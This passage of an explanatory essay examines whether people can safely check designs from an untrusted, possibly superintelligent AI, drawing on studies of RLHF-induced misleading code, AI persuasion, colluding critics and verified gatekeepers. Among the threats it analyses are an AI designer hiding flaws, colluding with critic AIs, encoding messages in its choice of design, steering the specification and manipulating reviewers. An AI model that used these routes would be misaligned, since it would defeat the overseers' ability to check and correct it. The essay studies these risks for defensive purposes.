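Suspecting unexplained complexity is often sensible, but a malicious design can also be simpler than a safe one. A heater program that outputs 2*x* is shorter than one that caps that output at 80, and far more dangerous. Even when a flaw adds code, it may add only the few lines needed to recognise eight readings that trigger it. Two honest programmers given the same job could easily write programs that differ by a thousand lines.

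It is also hard to know how complex a design needs to be. A reviewer can show that a program is needlessly long by writing a shorter one that does the same job. If she fails, a shorter one may still exist. No program can compute the shortest possible length in every case, for reasons similar to those behind Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

Many safe designs are complex too. Suppose one design in a thousand contains a planted flaw, and that every flawed design looks needlessly complex, as do 20% of the safe ones. An inspector who flagged every design that looked needlessly complex would flag about 201 in every thousand, and about 200 of those would be safe.

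The rule is more useful as a reason to send a design back. The engineer could refuse any program she cannot follow and ask for a plainer version, as Christiano suggests. She would reject many safe programs, but the designer would then have to hide the flaw in code that looks simple, which is harder but still possible. Programmers used to compete in the Underhanded C Contest to write clear, innocent-looking code that secretly did something malicious.

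### When training makes errors harder to see

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people spot a model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models. People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the model to get higher predicted ratings. If people rate some wrong answers highly, the model may learn to produce more of them.

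The researchers tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, who had three minutes to judge each answer about the stories. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers tried two sources of ratings for the story answers. For the programs, they imitated a hurried reviewer by rewarding the model whenever its code passed the two simplest tests.

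| Task | Reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Predicted judgements of arguments about stories | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. The reviewers spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the reviewers relied more on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the reviewer wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

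Later work casts doubt on part of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The program that rated the answers was not given the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

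When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three settings, the one that used chatbot preferences, and did not repeat the tests with people. They suspect that a strict limit on program length encouraged the dense code. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerates how much this happens in ordinary training.

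The criticism is strong on that point, but it matters less for inspection, because the reviewers accepted those wrong programs whatever caused the model to write them. Nobody trained the model to deceive, yet rewarding it for passing a rough imitation of a human check was enough to produce code that got past real people more often. A designer trying to fool a particular reviewer could presumably do better.

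### When there is too much to read

In June 2025 the technical head of a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes.

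| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Still, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more comments than similar changes by the same developers and took about 20% longer to get through review, so reviewers did not ignore the AI's work.

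Despite this, developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence that quality did not suddenly drop, but warn that their measures miss many defects. This result is reassuring about honest mistakes that show up quickly, but reveals much less about deliberate faults, because developers undo a change only after they notice a problem. Someone would notice a bad relay setting within weeks, but nobody would notice the fault that depends on eight readings until somebody used it. A hostile author could also try to place a fault among the 32% of changes that no person reviewed.

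This is one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, but public projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", which suggests people running many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

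### Reviewers with AI assistants

AI can also help people review complex designs, as Jan Leike, who has led safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding all the subtle bugs in a large program, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once a second AI points it out. This applies Christiano's argument about security flaws to everyday review.

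OpenAI researchers, including Leike, tested such a critic in 2024. It caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, though it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the critic raised fewer false alarms than the critic did alone. People had inserted some of the bugs on purpose, but had not designed them to exploit the critic's weaknesses.

AI help with code review was common by 2026. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which only 1% of developers had no experience of AI in code review. Some 79% used it to understand a change or guide their review, and 89% checked whether the AI's comments were valid. Between 13% and 23% let AI write review comments on its own. The survey found no sign that AI review solves the problem of having too many changes to read. It covered developers' habits and did not measure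 how many flaws they caught.

Debate is a stricter arrangement, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with questions about stories that the human judges could not read in full. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. One AI in each debate had to defend the wrong answer, so the experiment tested whether judges could withstand deliberate deception. But the other AI always argued for the right answer and had read the whole story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The factory's engineer cannot count on help from an AI that knows about the hidden fault.

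Anthropic has run a test in which the reviewers had no such ally. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams investigated a language model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its own reward system and to conceal this. The teams did not know the hidden aim, but three of them discovered it. The fourth could only send the model questions, while the successful teams could also examine its parameters and training data. This is the most encouraging result about deliberate concealment, but the teams were experts who had reason to be suspicious, and people had designed the concealment rather than a more intelligent AI.

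### Drexler's competing critics

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes building organisations around AI systems that check one another. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), several systems would compete to suggest plans while others competed to find faults in them. People would use this advice to choose a plan, specialised systems would carry it out in small steps, and others would monitor the results. Drexler thinks people could use superintelligent systems in this way without trusting any of them.

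The factory could ask five AI systems for a heater program and reward ten others for each fault they can demonstrate. If one critic finds the eight readings, the engineer can enter them herself. If another points out that relays wear out, she can look up how long they last. This would partly answer Wentworth's objection, because the critics may find faults she would not know to look for.

The critics might instead collude with the designer by keeping quiet about faults. Drexler argues that people can make this very difficult. Collusion is easier when there are only a few systems, they have similar histories and aims, and they can communicate freely and interact repeatedly. So he would use many different critics, restrict their communication, and give each one a single problem with no memory of earlier ones. He would also make sure that one honest critic is enough to expose a fault.

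As with proof checkers, extra critics help only if they are independent. Suppose each of ten critics has an 80% chance of joining a conspiracy to keep quiet. The chance that all ten join is about 11% if they decide independently, but 80% if they are copies of one model that all decide the same way.

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to find a way around such arrangements. A designer could commit itself to sharing its gains with any critic that approved its design, and a critic able to analyse the designer's code could confirm that the commitment was real. Or the designer could hide in the design a new AI that would divide the gains between them, in a form that the critic would recognise and people would not. Drexler can restrict most communication between the systems, but the critic still has to read the design, so neither system would need to send the other a separate message.

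Yudkowsky says that the method based on commitments requires more than human-level intelligence, so his objection is weaker when the critics are less advanced. Christiano does not think the objection clearly defeats schemes in which AIs check one another, even when the AIs are very powerful. Drexler's case is also stronger when a critic can prove its point with a simple demonstration. If the designer and the critic give the engineer long technical arguments that she cannot follow, she again has to decide whom to trust, even if neither tries to manipulate her.

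Critics can also miss the same fault without colluding. If they learned from similar code and textbooks, and none of those mention relay wear, ten critics may be no better than one at catching the faults it causes. A factory could measure this by planting faults and counting how many all the critics miss. But the count would cover only the kinds of fault its engineers thought to plant.

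## Whether a superintelligent designer could manipulate the human checker

The engineer who reviews the factory's heater program might approve it because she never notices the fault that eight particular readings trigger. Or she might notice something odd but approve the program because the designer's notes persuaded her that it didn't matter. More careful reading would help her find the fault, but it may not protect her from being persuaded, since the designer wrote everything she reads.

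The designer can influence the human checker without meeting her, through how it explains the design, which acceptable design it chooses to submit, or what advice it gives on the specification.

### Whether a person could resist

Bensinger doubted that people could safely rely on a human reviewer whom a superintelligence was trying to manipulate. Tegmark and Omohundro also think advanced AI will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they warn that giving a small group great power makes its members targets. Because a hostile AI could easily manufacture evidence, they conclude that only a mathematical proof deserves complete trust. Under their scheme, manipulating an official would achieve nothing, because the hardware controlling a dangerous machine would check only conditions people had set in advance.

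The designer chooses what the engineer reads, and her decision depends partly on it, so there is a case for this pessimism even if nobody can name a particular trick. Nobody can prove that she would reject a dangerous design whatever text came with it, because nobody has a formal model of her. She is therefore unverified by the worst-case standard that the factory applies to programs.

This does not show that some text would make her approve a dangerous design, or that a designer could find it. A designer can search for flaws in a proof checker by running its own copy a billion times, but it has no copy of the engineer. It must predict her reactions from what it knows about her and about people in general, and a failed attempt may make her suspicious. People disagree about how much these obstacles would hinder a superintelligence. Experiments can measure how well current AI persuades people,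 but they cannot settle the question before a superintelligence exists.

### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A conversation with AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, and every group of human persuaders had a smaller effect.

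| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. In a separate comparison within each study, this training cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1.

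In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These models therefore did not show the superhuman skill at choosing words that the more alarming predictions depend on.

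More worrying for a reviewer, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. An engineer reading a long explanation may be misled in the same way unless she checks the claims one at a time.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. A factory might therefore benefit from having the engineer confirm her approval some months after she last read the designer's notes. This would slow the factory down, and nobody has tested whether opinions about designs fade as political opinions do.

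### From a conversation to a technical check

Sceptics doubt that these results hold outside the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI out-persuades experts in studies. He argues, however, that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. He also cites an earlier analysis of seven studies in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. *Don’t Panic Yet*, a report from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that other factors, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more than AI in recent national elections, partly because mass persuasion is inherently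 difficult.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will easily swing elections, but they apply less to the engineer. Most voters ignore most political messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-minute conversation is hard to obtain outside a paid study, but the factory pays the engineer to study the designer's work for a week. Knowing that an AI wrote it may not protect her either. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments in which participants were told in advance that they would be talking to an AI. The chatbots still moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris, and they shifted opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points.

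The engineer has other advantages over these voters. No test would settle whether a policy is wise, but if the designer claims that a program's output never exceeds 80, she can run the program or ask for a proof. She can also take her time, consult colleagues and assume from the start that the designer is hostile. Expertise alone may help only a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the topic and 5.4 among those who knew more.

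A designer therefore gains most from persuasion where the engineer has to rely on judgement. Persuasion cannot make a proof checker accept a false step, but it might convince the engineer that a harm is too unlikely to include in the specification, or that an unexplained part of the program is harmless. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A false reason that the engineer has no time to inspect would affect her much like any other deception.

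Average effects are also a poor guide to rare successes, and a designer may need only one. Suppose one reviewer in a hundred would approve a dangerous design after reading a certain explanation. If the designer sends the design and explanation to a hundred factories, each with one reviewer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will approve it.

The informal "AI box" role-plays are weak evidence that a reviewer would give in, though people sometimes cite them for this. One person plays an AI that wants to be released, and another plays a gatekeeper who can refuse. Yudkowsky played the AI five times in the 2000s, and the gatekeeper released him in three of the games, so some people who expected to refuse did not. But five games with volunteers are a tiny sample, and the players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what happened. The gatekeepers were releasing a character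 in a game and had no design to check. Yudkowsky is also human, so the games do not measure what a superintelligence could do.

### Keeping the designer's words out of the verdict

The factory can avoid much of this risk by relying on the proof checker's verdict and giving the engineer none of the designer's notes.

Paul Christiano examined an extreme version of this arrangement in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle whose messages must pass through a filter. He argued that letting valid proofs through would be unsafe, because a correct proof of a famous theorem could also contain a threat. The filter should therefore report only whether the genie has found a proof. In a similar later proposal, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, the checker discards the proof after reporting whether it is valid. People rarely need to read a machine-checked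 proof, so discarding it loses little.

Both proposals also fix when the result appears. If a designer could choose which of 1,024 seconds to answer in, that choice would convey another 10 bits, because 2^10 = 1,024.

If the designer's explanation of its new way of hardening steel were withheld, metallurgists could no longer test that explanation. They would have to do without the method or rely on a proof, which would need a model of the steel that they do not have.

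Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on a reference site that covers AI alignment, lists getting a truthful explanation from an AI as an unsolved problem. If developers reward an AI for how well people think they understand something, the AI has a reason to look for whatever text produces that impression, whether or not it is true. The page also mentions AI systems that would model human minds in only a very limited way, or not at all. Such a system would be bad at manipulating a reviewer, but the factory would have to know that its designer was one of these systems, and so would be trusting the designer again.

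### How much a choice can carry

A designer that may not write a word to the engineer can still choose what to submit. If *N* designs meet the specification, its choice can stand for any of *N* different messages, so it carries

log₂ *N* bits.

If a million designs are acceptable, the designer's choice among them can carry log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, of information. A letter of the alphabet takes about 4.7 bits, so the designer could spell out a four-letter word.

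But real programs usually have far more than a million acceptable versions. If a program has 1,000 separate pairs of lines whose order makes no difference, there are 2^1,000 equivalent versions. Choosing one of them conveys 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 200 letters. The factory could close this channel by having a machine put each pair in alphabetical order and rename all the variables before anyone reads the code.

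Even 20 bits can be dangerous if the designer uses them to select a design instead of to send a message, because 20 bits are just enough to pick one design out of about a million. Suppose that one acceptable design in a million does some harm that the specification fails to rule out. A factory that picked an acceptable design at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting the harmful one, but a hostile designer that can recognise it will submit it every time. Christiano therefore thought that the designer should have no freedom beyond giving a correct answer.

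### Asking for the first acceptable design

One way to remove the choice is to put all possible designs in a fixed order and ask for the first acceptable one, so that only one answer is correct.

Christiano proposed to find it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose each design is a string of four binary digits, and the acceptable ones are 0110, 1011 and 1100. The factory asks whether any acceptable design begins with 0. The AI shows 0110 to the checker, which outputs only "yes". The factory then asks whether any begins with 00. The AI has none to show, so the answer is "no" and the second digit must be 1. After two more rounds the factory has the whole design, 0110. This method takes up to two questions per digit, but Christiano described a more complicated version that would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long.

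The AI cannot fake a "yes", because the checker demands an example, but it can fake a "no" by withholding one. If it gives no example for 0, the factory moves on to 1 and ends up with 1011. If it also gives no example for 10, the factory gets 1100. The AI can therefore steer the factory to any of the three designs, so it has as much choice as before.

Christiano hoped to prevent this with incentives. Each question would be answered by a new AI that cared more about being released than about anything else. The operator would release it if it produced a valid example and destroy it otherwise. Readers objected that the AIs might cooperate without communicating, each keeping quiet so that they would all benefit from the final answer. Christiano defended the scheme at first, but later added a note that it "doesn't work at all".

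*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests requiring evidence for "no" as well. There may be no short proof that every design beginning with 0 is unacceptable, but a checker can sometimes verify such a claim by asking random questions. Suppose a supplier claims that two powders are different, and the factory cannot tell them apart. A technician secretly tosses a coin to decide which powder to send, and the supplier has to identify it. If the powders are identical, the supplier can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

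Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. They have shown that a fast checker who asks secret random questions can verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution would take. The checker can make the chance of error as small as they like. According to the post, it is unclear how much extra work the AI would have to do.

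The AI then has to give the correct answer or none at all. It could still withhold answers to steer people towards the questions it wants them to ask, which the post calls a potentially fatal obstacle. If the factory asks 20 questions and continues even when the AI doesn't answer, the AI can choose among 2^20 patterns of answers and silences, which is again 20 bits. If the factory fixes the questions in advance and stops at the first silence, there are only 21 possible outcomes, or about 4.4 bits. That rule also makes the factory stop at the first problem an honest AI cannot solve.

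Removing the designer's influence does not make the answer safe. In Christiano's example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity, in which case the first acceptable cure would probably do so too. If the factory specifies only the limit of 80 and asks for the shortest program, it may well get the idle controller again.

### Requests that are hard to fake

*Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, a 2022 post written as a dialogue, proposes focusing on requests that an AI would find hard to pretend it had fulfilled. One example is a request to prove a mathematical conjecture, since a machine can check the proof. A persuasive essay on how to make AI safe would be much easier to fake.

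The post suggests asking for a narrow program that produces answers instead of asking for an answer. Someone who wants a good chess move could ask for a chess program, test it against other programs and then use it to find the move. The AI would not know which position the person had in mind, so it would be harder for it to target that position with bad advice. People could also insist on a simple, general program, in which a special exception, like the one for a reading of 73 in the altered heater program, would look suspicious.

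The post also recommends limiting what the AI can express. An AI that reviews code might be allowed to highlight a line or supply an input that causes trouble, but not to write a paragraph about it. The sceptical character in the dialogue replies that pointing at something still influences what people think about, much as a magician directs an audience's attention. This is true, but a highlight has much less influence than a paragraph. Highlighting one line of a 5,000-line program conveys about 12 bits of information, and the engineer can examine the line herself.

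The larger hope is that each checked program would help people check the next, until they could build an AI they had good reason to trust. The post presents this as an outline and claims only that the total risk could be well below 50%. One commenter thought such measures could never give more than a probability of safety, since a superintelligence might see a flaw in the checks that people had missed. The risk also accumulates, so if each of ten steps independently has a 5% chance of letting a trick through, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

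The same commenter pointed out that finding the right specification is one of the hardest parts of formal verification, and that it seems especially difficult to hand over to an unfriendly AI. This limits the whole proposal, because success is hard to fake when people can state exactly what would count as success, and they cannot yet do so for most of what they would want from a superintelligence.

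### Influence through the specification

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to help with specifications. If the untrusted designer provides that help, it regains the influence that the other precautions took away.

Suppose the factory asks the AI how to word the limit on the heater. The AI recommends limiting the average output over an hour to 80, and gives a plausible reason about brief peaks. The engineer agrees and finalizes the specification before she sees any design. A program that outputs 146 for half an hour and 0 for the other half has an average of 73, so it meets the specification. The proof is valid and the machine correctly accepts it. The heater is unsafe because of advice the AI gave before the check began, even though nobody has read anything about the program.

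Fixing the specification in advance stops a designer from adjusting it to suit a finished design, but a designer that helps write the specification can plan its design first and shape the specification to fit. The factory is safer if its own engineers write the first version and let the AI respond only with concrete cases, which the engineers can judge without trusting the AI. An AI that meant to exploit the hourly average would leave out the case that revealed the problem, so the engineers would also need to look for gaps themselves and ask systems that had no part in the design to do the same.

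Specifications also have to change as circumstances do. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest rules for changing other rules, such as an exact voting procedure that the hardware would enforce. The procedure would stop one corrupt official from rewriting the limits on a dangerous machine, and a large electorate is harder to bribe than a small committee. But the hardware would only count the votes, so a hostile AI could still try to persuade the voters. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after a single conversation with an AI.

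## What remains useful if every unverified design is rejected

The factory could run only programs that come with a valid proof, whatever its engineer thinks of them. A designer who could talk her into anything would then gain little, because her opinion would not affect which programs run. The commenter who questioned Bensinger in 2022 proposed something similar.

An unsafe design can still pass if the specification, the world model or the trusted base has a fault. But many designs can share these three components, so the factory's engineers can keep improving them, whereas each unproved program would need its own inspection. The tradeoff is that the factory rejects every safe design that nobody has proved safe.

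### What a rejection costs

Suppose a new heater program would save the factory £10,000 if it is safe and burn down a £1 million building if it is not. If *u* is the chance that the program is unsafe, running it without a proof is worth, on average,

(1 − *u*) × £10,000 − *u* × £1,000,000.

Rejecting an unproved program neither saves nor loses money on average when *u* is about 1%. The factory loses about £9,000 per rejection if a contractor's programs are unsafe one time in a thousand, and saves about £495,000 if a designer's programs are unsafe half the time. The factory can therefore apply the rule without trusting the designer, but it needs some idea of how often the designer's programs are unsafe to know whether the rule is worth having. Software companies that run their own engineers' unproved code are making a reasonable choice.

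If the possible loss were much larger, say £1 trillion, the break-even chance would be one in 100 million, and no designer's reputation could establish that the risk was that low. The rule therefore makes most sense for designs that could cause a catastrophe.

Rejecting a design can also do harm, because the old one stays in use. Suppose an electricity network has ten blackouts a year and an AI's new controller would reduce them to one. The controller would fail a specification that allowed no blackouts, and the network would continue to have ten a year. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, includes specifications that limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. The new controller could meet such a specification, but proving this would still require a good model of the network.

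### Which designs would pass

AI considerably widened the range of provable software in the autumn of 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average almost 1.5 million lines per library.

In November, Google DeepMind published a proof about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents defined in Lean how an Arm processor and a Linux program behave. They then worked with people on specifications for the encryption and wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the mathematics behind it. Another 5.3 million lines connect the compiled program to the definitions, one instruction at a time,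 so nobody has to trust the compiler.

ETV Bharat, an Indian news site, reported in November 2026 that human experts reviewed every specification and that the verification took four weeks. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. This was a sensible test because a specification that was too weak might have let the bugs through, but it covered only two known faults.

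UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* explains that the project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app, and went faster because the Signal Foundation had already verified some of the code. DeepMind did not disclose the cost. Despite the project's limited scope, ETV Bharat's Punjabi headline claims that Google's AI has proved that nobody else can read a user's WhatsApp chats. Spyware on either person's phone could still read a message once the phone had decrypted it.

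Encryption libraries, compilers and small operating system kernels suit the rule because people can state fairly exactly what these programs should do. Plans and schedules can suit it too. An AI could propose how to run a power grid for the next day, with a proof that no line exceeds its limit in the operator's model, and nobody would need to know how it found the plan. Ammann expects uses such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

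Rejecting every unverified design would rule out much of what people hope to get from advanced AI. Verifying a new medicine would require a model of the human body that nobody has, and a more capable language model would be far too large for today's verifiers. A factory would have to reject a new way of hardening steel that nobody could verify, even if it worked perfectly. Bensinger knew of no way to save the world using only designs that people could check, and Yudkowsky thinks there is none. No design that can be verified today is a counterexample. But a verified design can be useful without saving the world, and software that resists attack is the best example so far.

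### The helicopter and its camera

In the 2010s DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to build vehicle software without the kinds of bug that attackers exploit. A red team of professional attackers found the original vehicles easy to take over. The engineers then rebuilt important parts of the software using verified components, including the seL4 kernel.

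One of the vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. For one test, the organisers gave the red team control of the part of the on-board computer that handled the camera, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The red team could crash that part but could not break out of it or disturb the flight.

The engineers could run the camera software without a proof of its correctness because seL4 kept it in a separate compartment, and the proofs about seL4 covered that isolation. If they had required a proof for every program on board, they would have had to remove the camera software or spend years verifying it.

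The tests are good evidence that the barrier worked, though a few weeks of failed attacks cannot show that no attack exists. The proofs do show this if their assumptions hold, and the red team was in effect testing those assumptions. Attackers have also improved since then. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, notes that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security.

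Engineers can put a similar barrier around a machine's physical behaviour. Suppose an unverified neural network controls the heater for a tank of water that must never exceed 95 °C. The heater can warm the water by at most 3 degrees a minute, and the water can warm by at most another 4 degrees after the power goes off. A small verified program reads the temperature every minute and cuts the power if the reading is above 88 °C.

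After a reading of 88 °C or less, the water can reach at most 88 + 3 = 91 °C by the next reading. If the program then cuts the power, the water reaches at most 91 + 4 = 95 °C. This holds whatever the network does, so the factory can use a network that nobody understands. But the network can never hold the water at 90 °C, even if it could do so safely.

Ammann describes a more general version, in which a monitor switches from the main controller to a backup, and the proof covers all three together. This design requires a backup that is always safe. Cutting the power is enough for a water tank, but an aircraft's backup has to be able to land it. It is hard to think of an equivalent for an AI that gives medical advice or writes political speeches.

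### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

ARIA has tried to develop this approach for powerful AI in its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author on the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, directed the programme. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification and a world model and blocks any that lack a proof.

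ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had separate strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One team studied supply chains for medicines, interviewing more than 80 people in the industry and building mathematical models of their work, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. For the machine learning strand, ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million.

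ARIA cancelled that grant in November 2025, shortly after applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have found no application worth funding. He decided instead to broaden the tools so that any capable AI could use them.

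ARIA later dropped its next planned call for physical applications too. It said the programme was based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a safer way of providing it would have greatly reduced the danger. According to ARIA, that hypothesis had turned out to be false. This is a serious problem for any gatekeeper, however good its proofs, because a gatekeeper offers no protection from an AI that somebody runs without one.

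Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then succeeded Dalrymple as director. In her thesis of May 2026, she moves the £18 million to the tools. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and shifts the focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The tools would apply, on a large scale, the rule of accepting a design only if it is proved. One is a database where many AI agents could work on the same model at once, and which could reject any change that came without a proof. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, and the software would help by flagging unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

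ARIA offered £20 million in May 2026 for teams to build verified security software with the help of AI. It plans to fund three to six "blue teams", with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent red team. They will work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves its main security properties, while the red team watches.
2. For one week, the red team attacks the component.
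3. For one week, the blue team studies the attacks and chooses its next target.

This is a better test than most verified software gets. The red team can look for gaps in the specification and the assumptions, which a proof checker cannot find. ARIA will also require the blue teams to publish their specifications and proofs.

ARIA had intended to choose the first teams by the end of July and start work in September. In mid-November, ARIA's applicant page, *Safeguarded AI*, still said the successful teams would be announced "in the coming months". Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as the deadline for another round of proposals. Without named teams or published attack results, nobody outside the programme can yet compare its work with HACMS.

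### Verifying what surrounds the AI

The programme has moved from checking what a powerful AI produces to strengthening the software that such an AI might attack. This requires knowing much less about the AI. A water company that installs a verified firewall doesn't need to know which model an attacker is using or what goals that model has.

Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a firewall for connections between two fixed points. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for many of these connections but now send the data over the internet. A verified device at each end could reject every message that did not come from the other device. ARIA favours components that companies can add to existing systems, because critical infrastructure contains a lot of old software and is hard to shut down for repairs.

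ARIA argues that attackers have an advantage only because of how people build software today. A defender has to close every hole, and an attacker needs to find just one. But a program reached over a wire receives only bits, so its possible behaviour is limited, and if a proof shows that no input can make it do something forbidden, there is no hole to find. The proof has to extend down through the compiled code to the processor, which ARIA acknowledges is often impossible today, partly because chip makers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

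The main objection is that an AI can act outside whatever people have verified. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. But an AI that persuades an employee to reveal a password has those credentials, so it can log in even if the proof is correct. ARIA excludes such deception from its claim, along with badly configured systems, corrupted suppliers and physical leaks. It estimates that the attacks its claim covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

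Closing some routes may do little to stop a determined attacker. If an AI has ten independent ways into a company, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 89%. If the company closes four of them completely, the chance is still 74%. Verification helps more if the remaining routes are slow, expensive or likely to alert someone. ARIA points out that it also frees people to watch those routes.

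In *Cyber Defence*, a newspaper report on companies that want to verify the world's software with AI, Metz adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. A verified firewall that forwards every correctly signed command will also forward one to open all the sluice gates.

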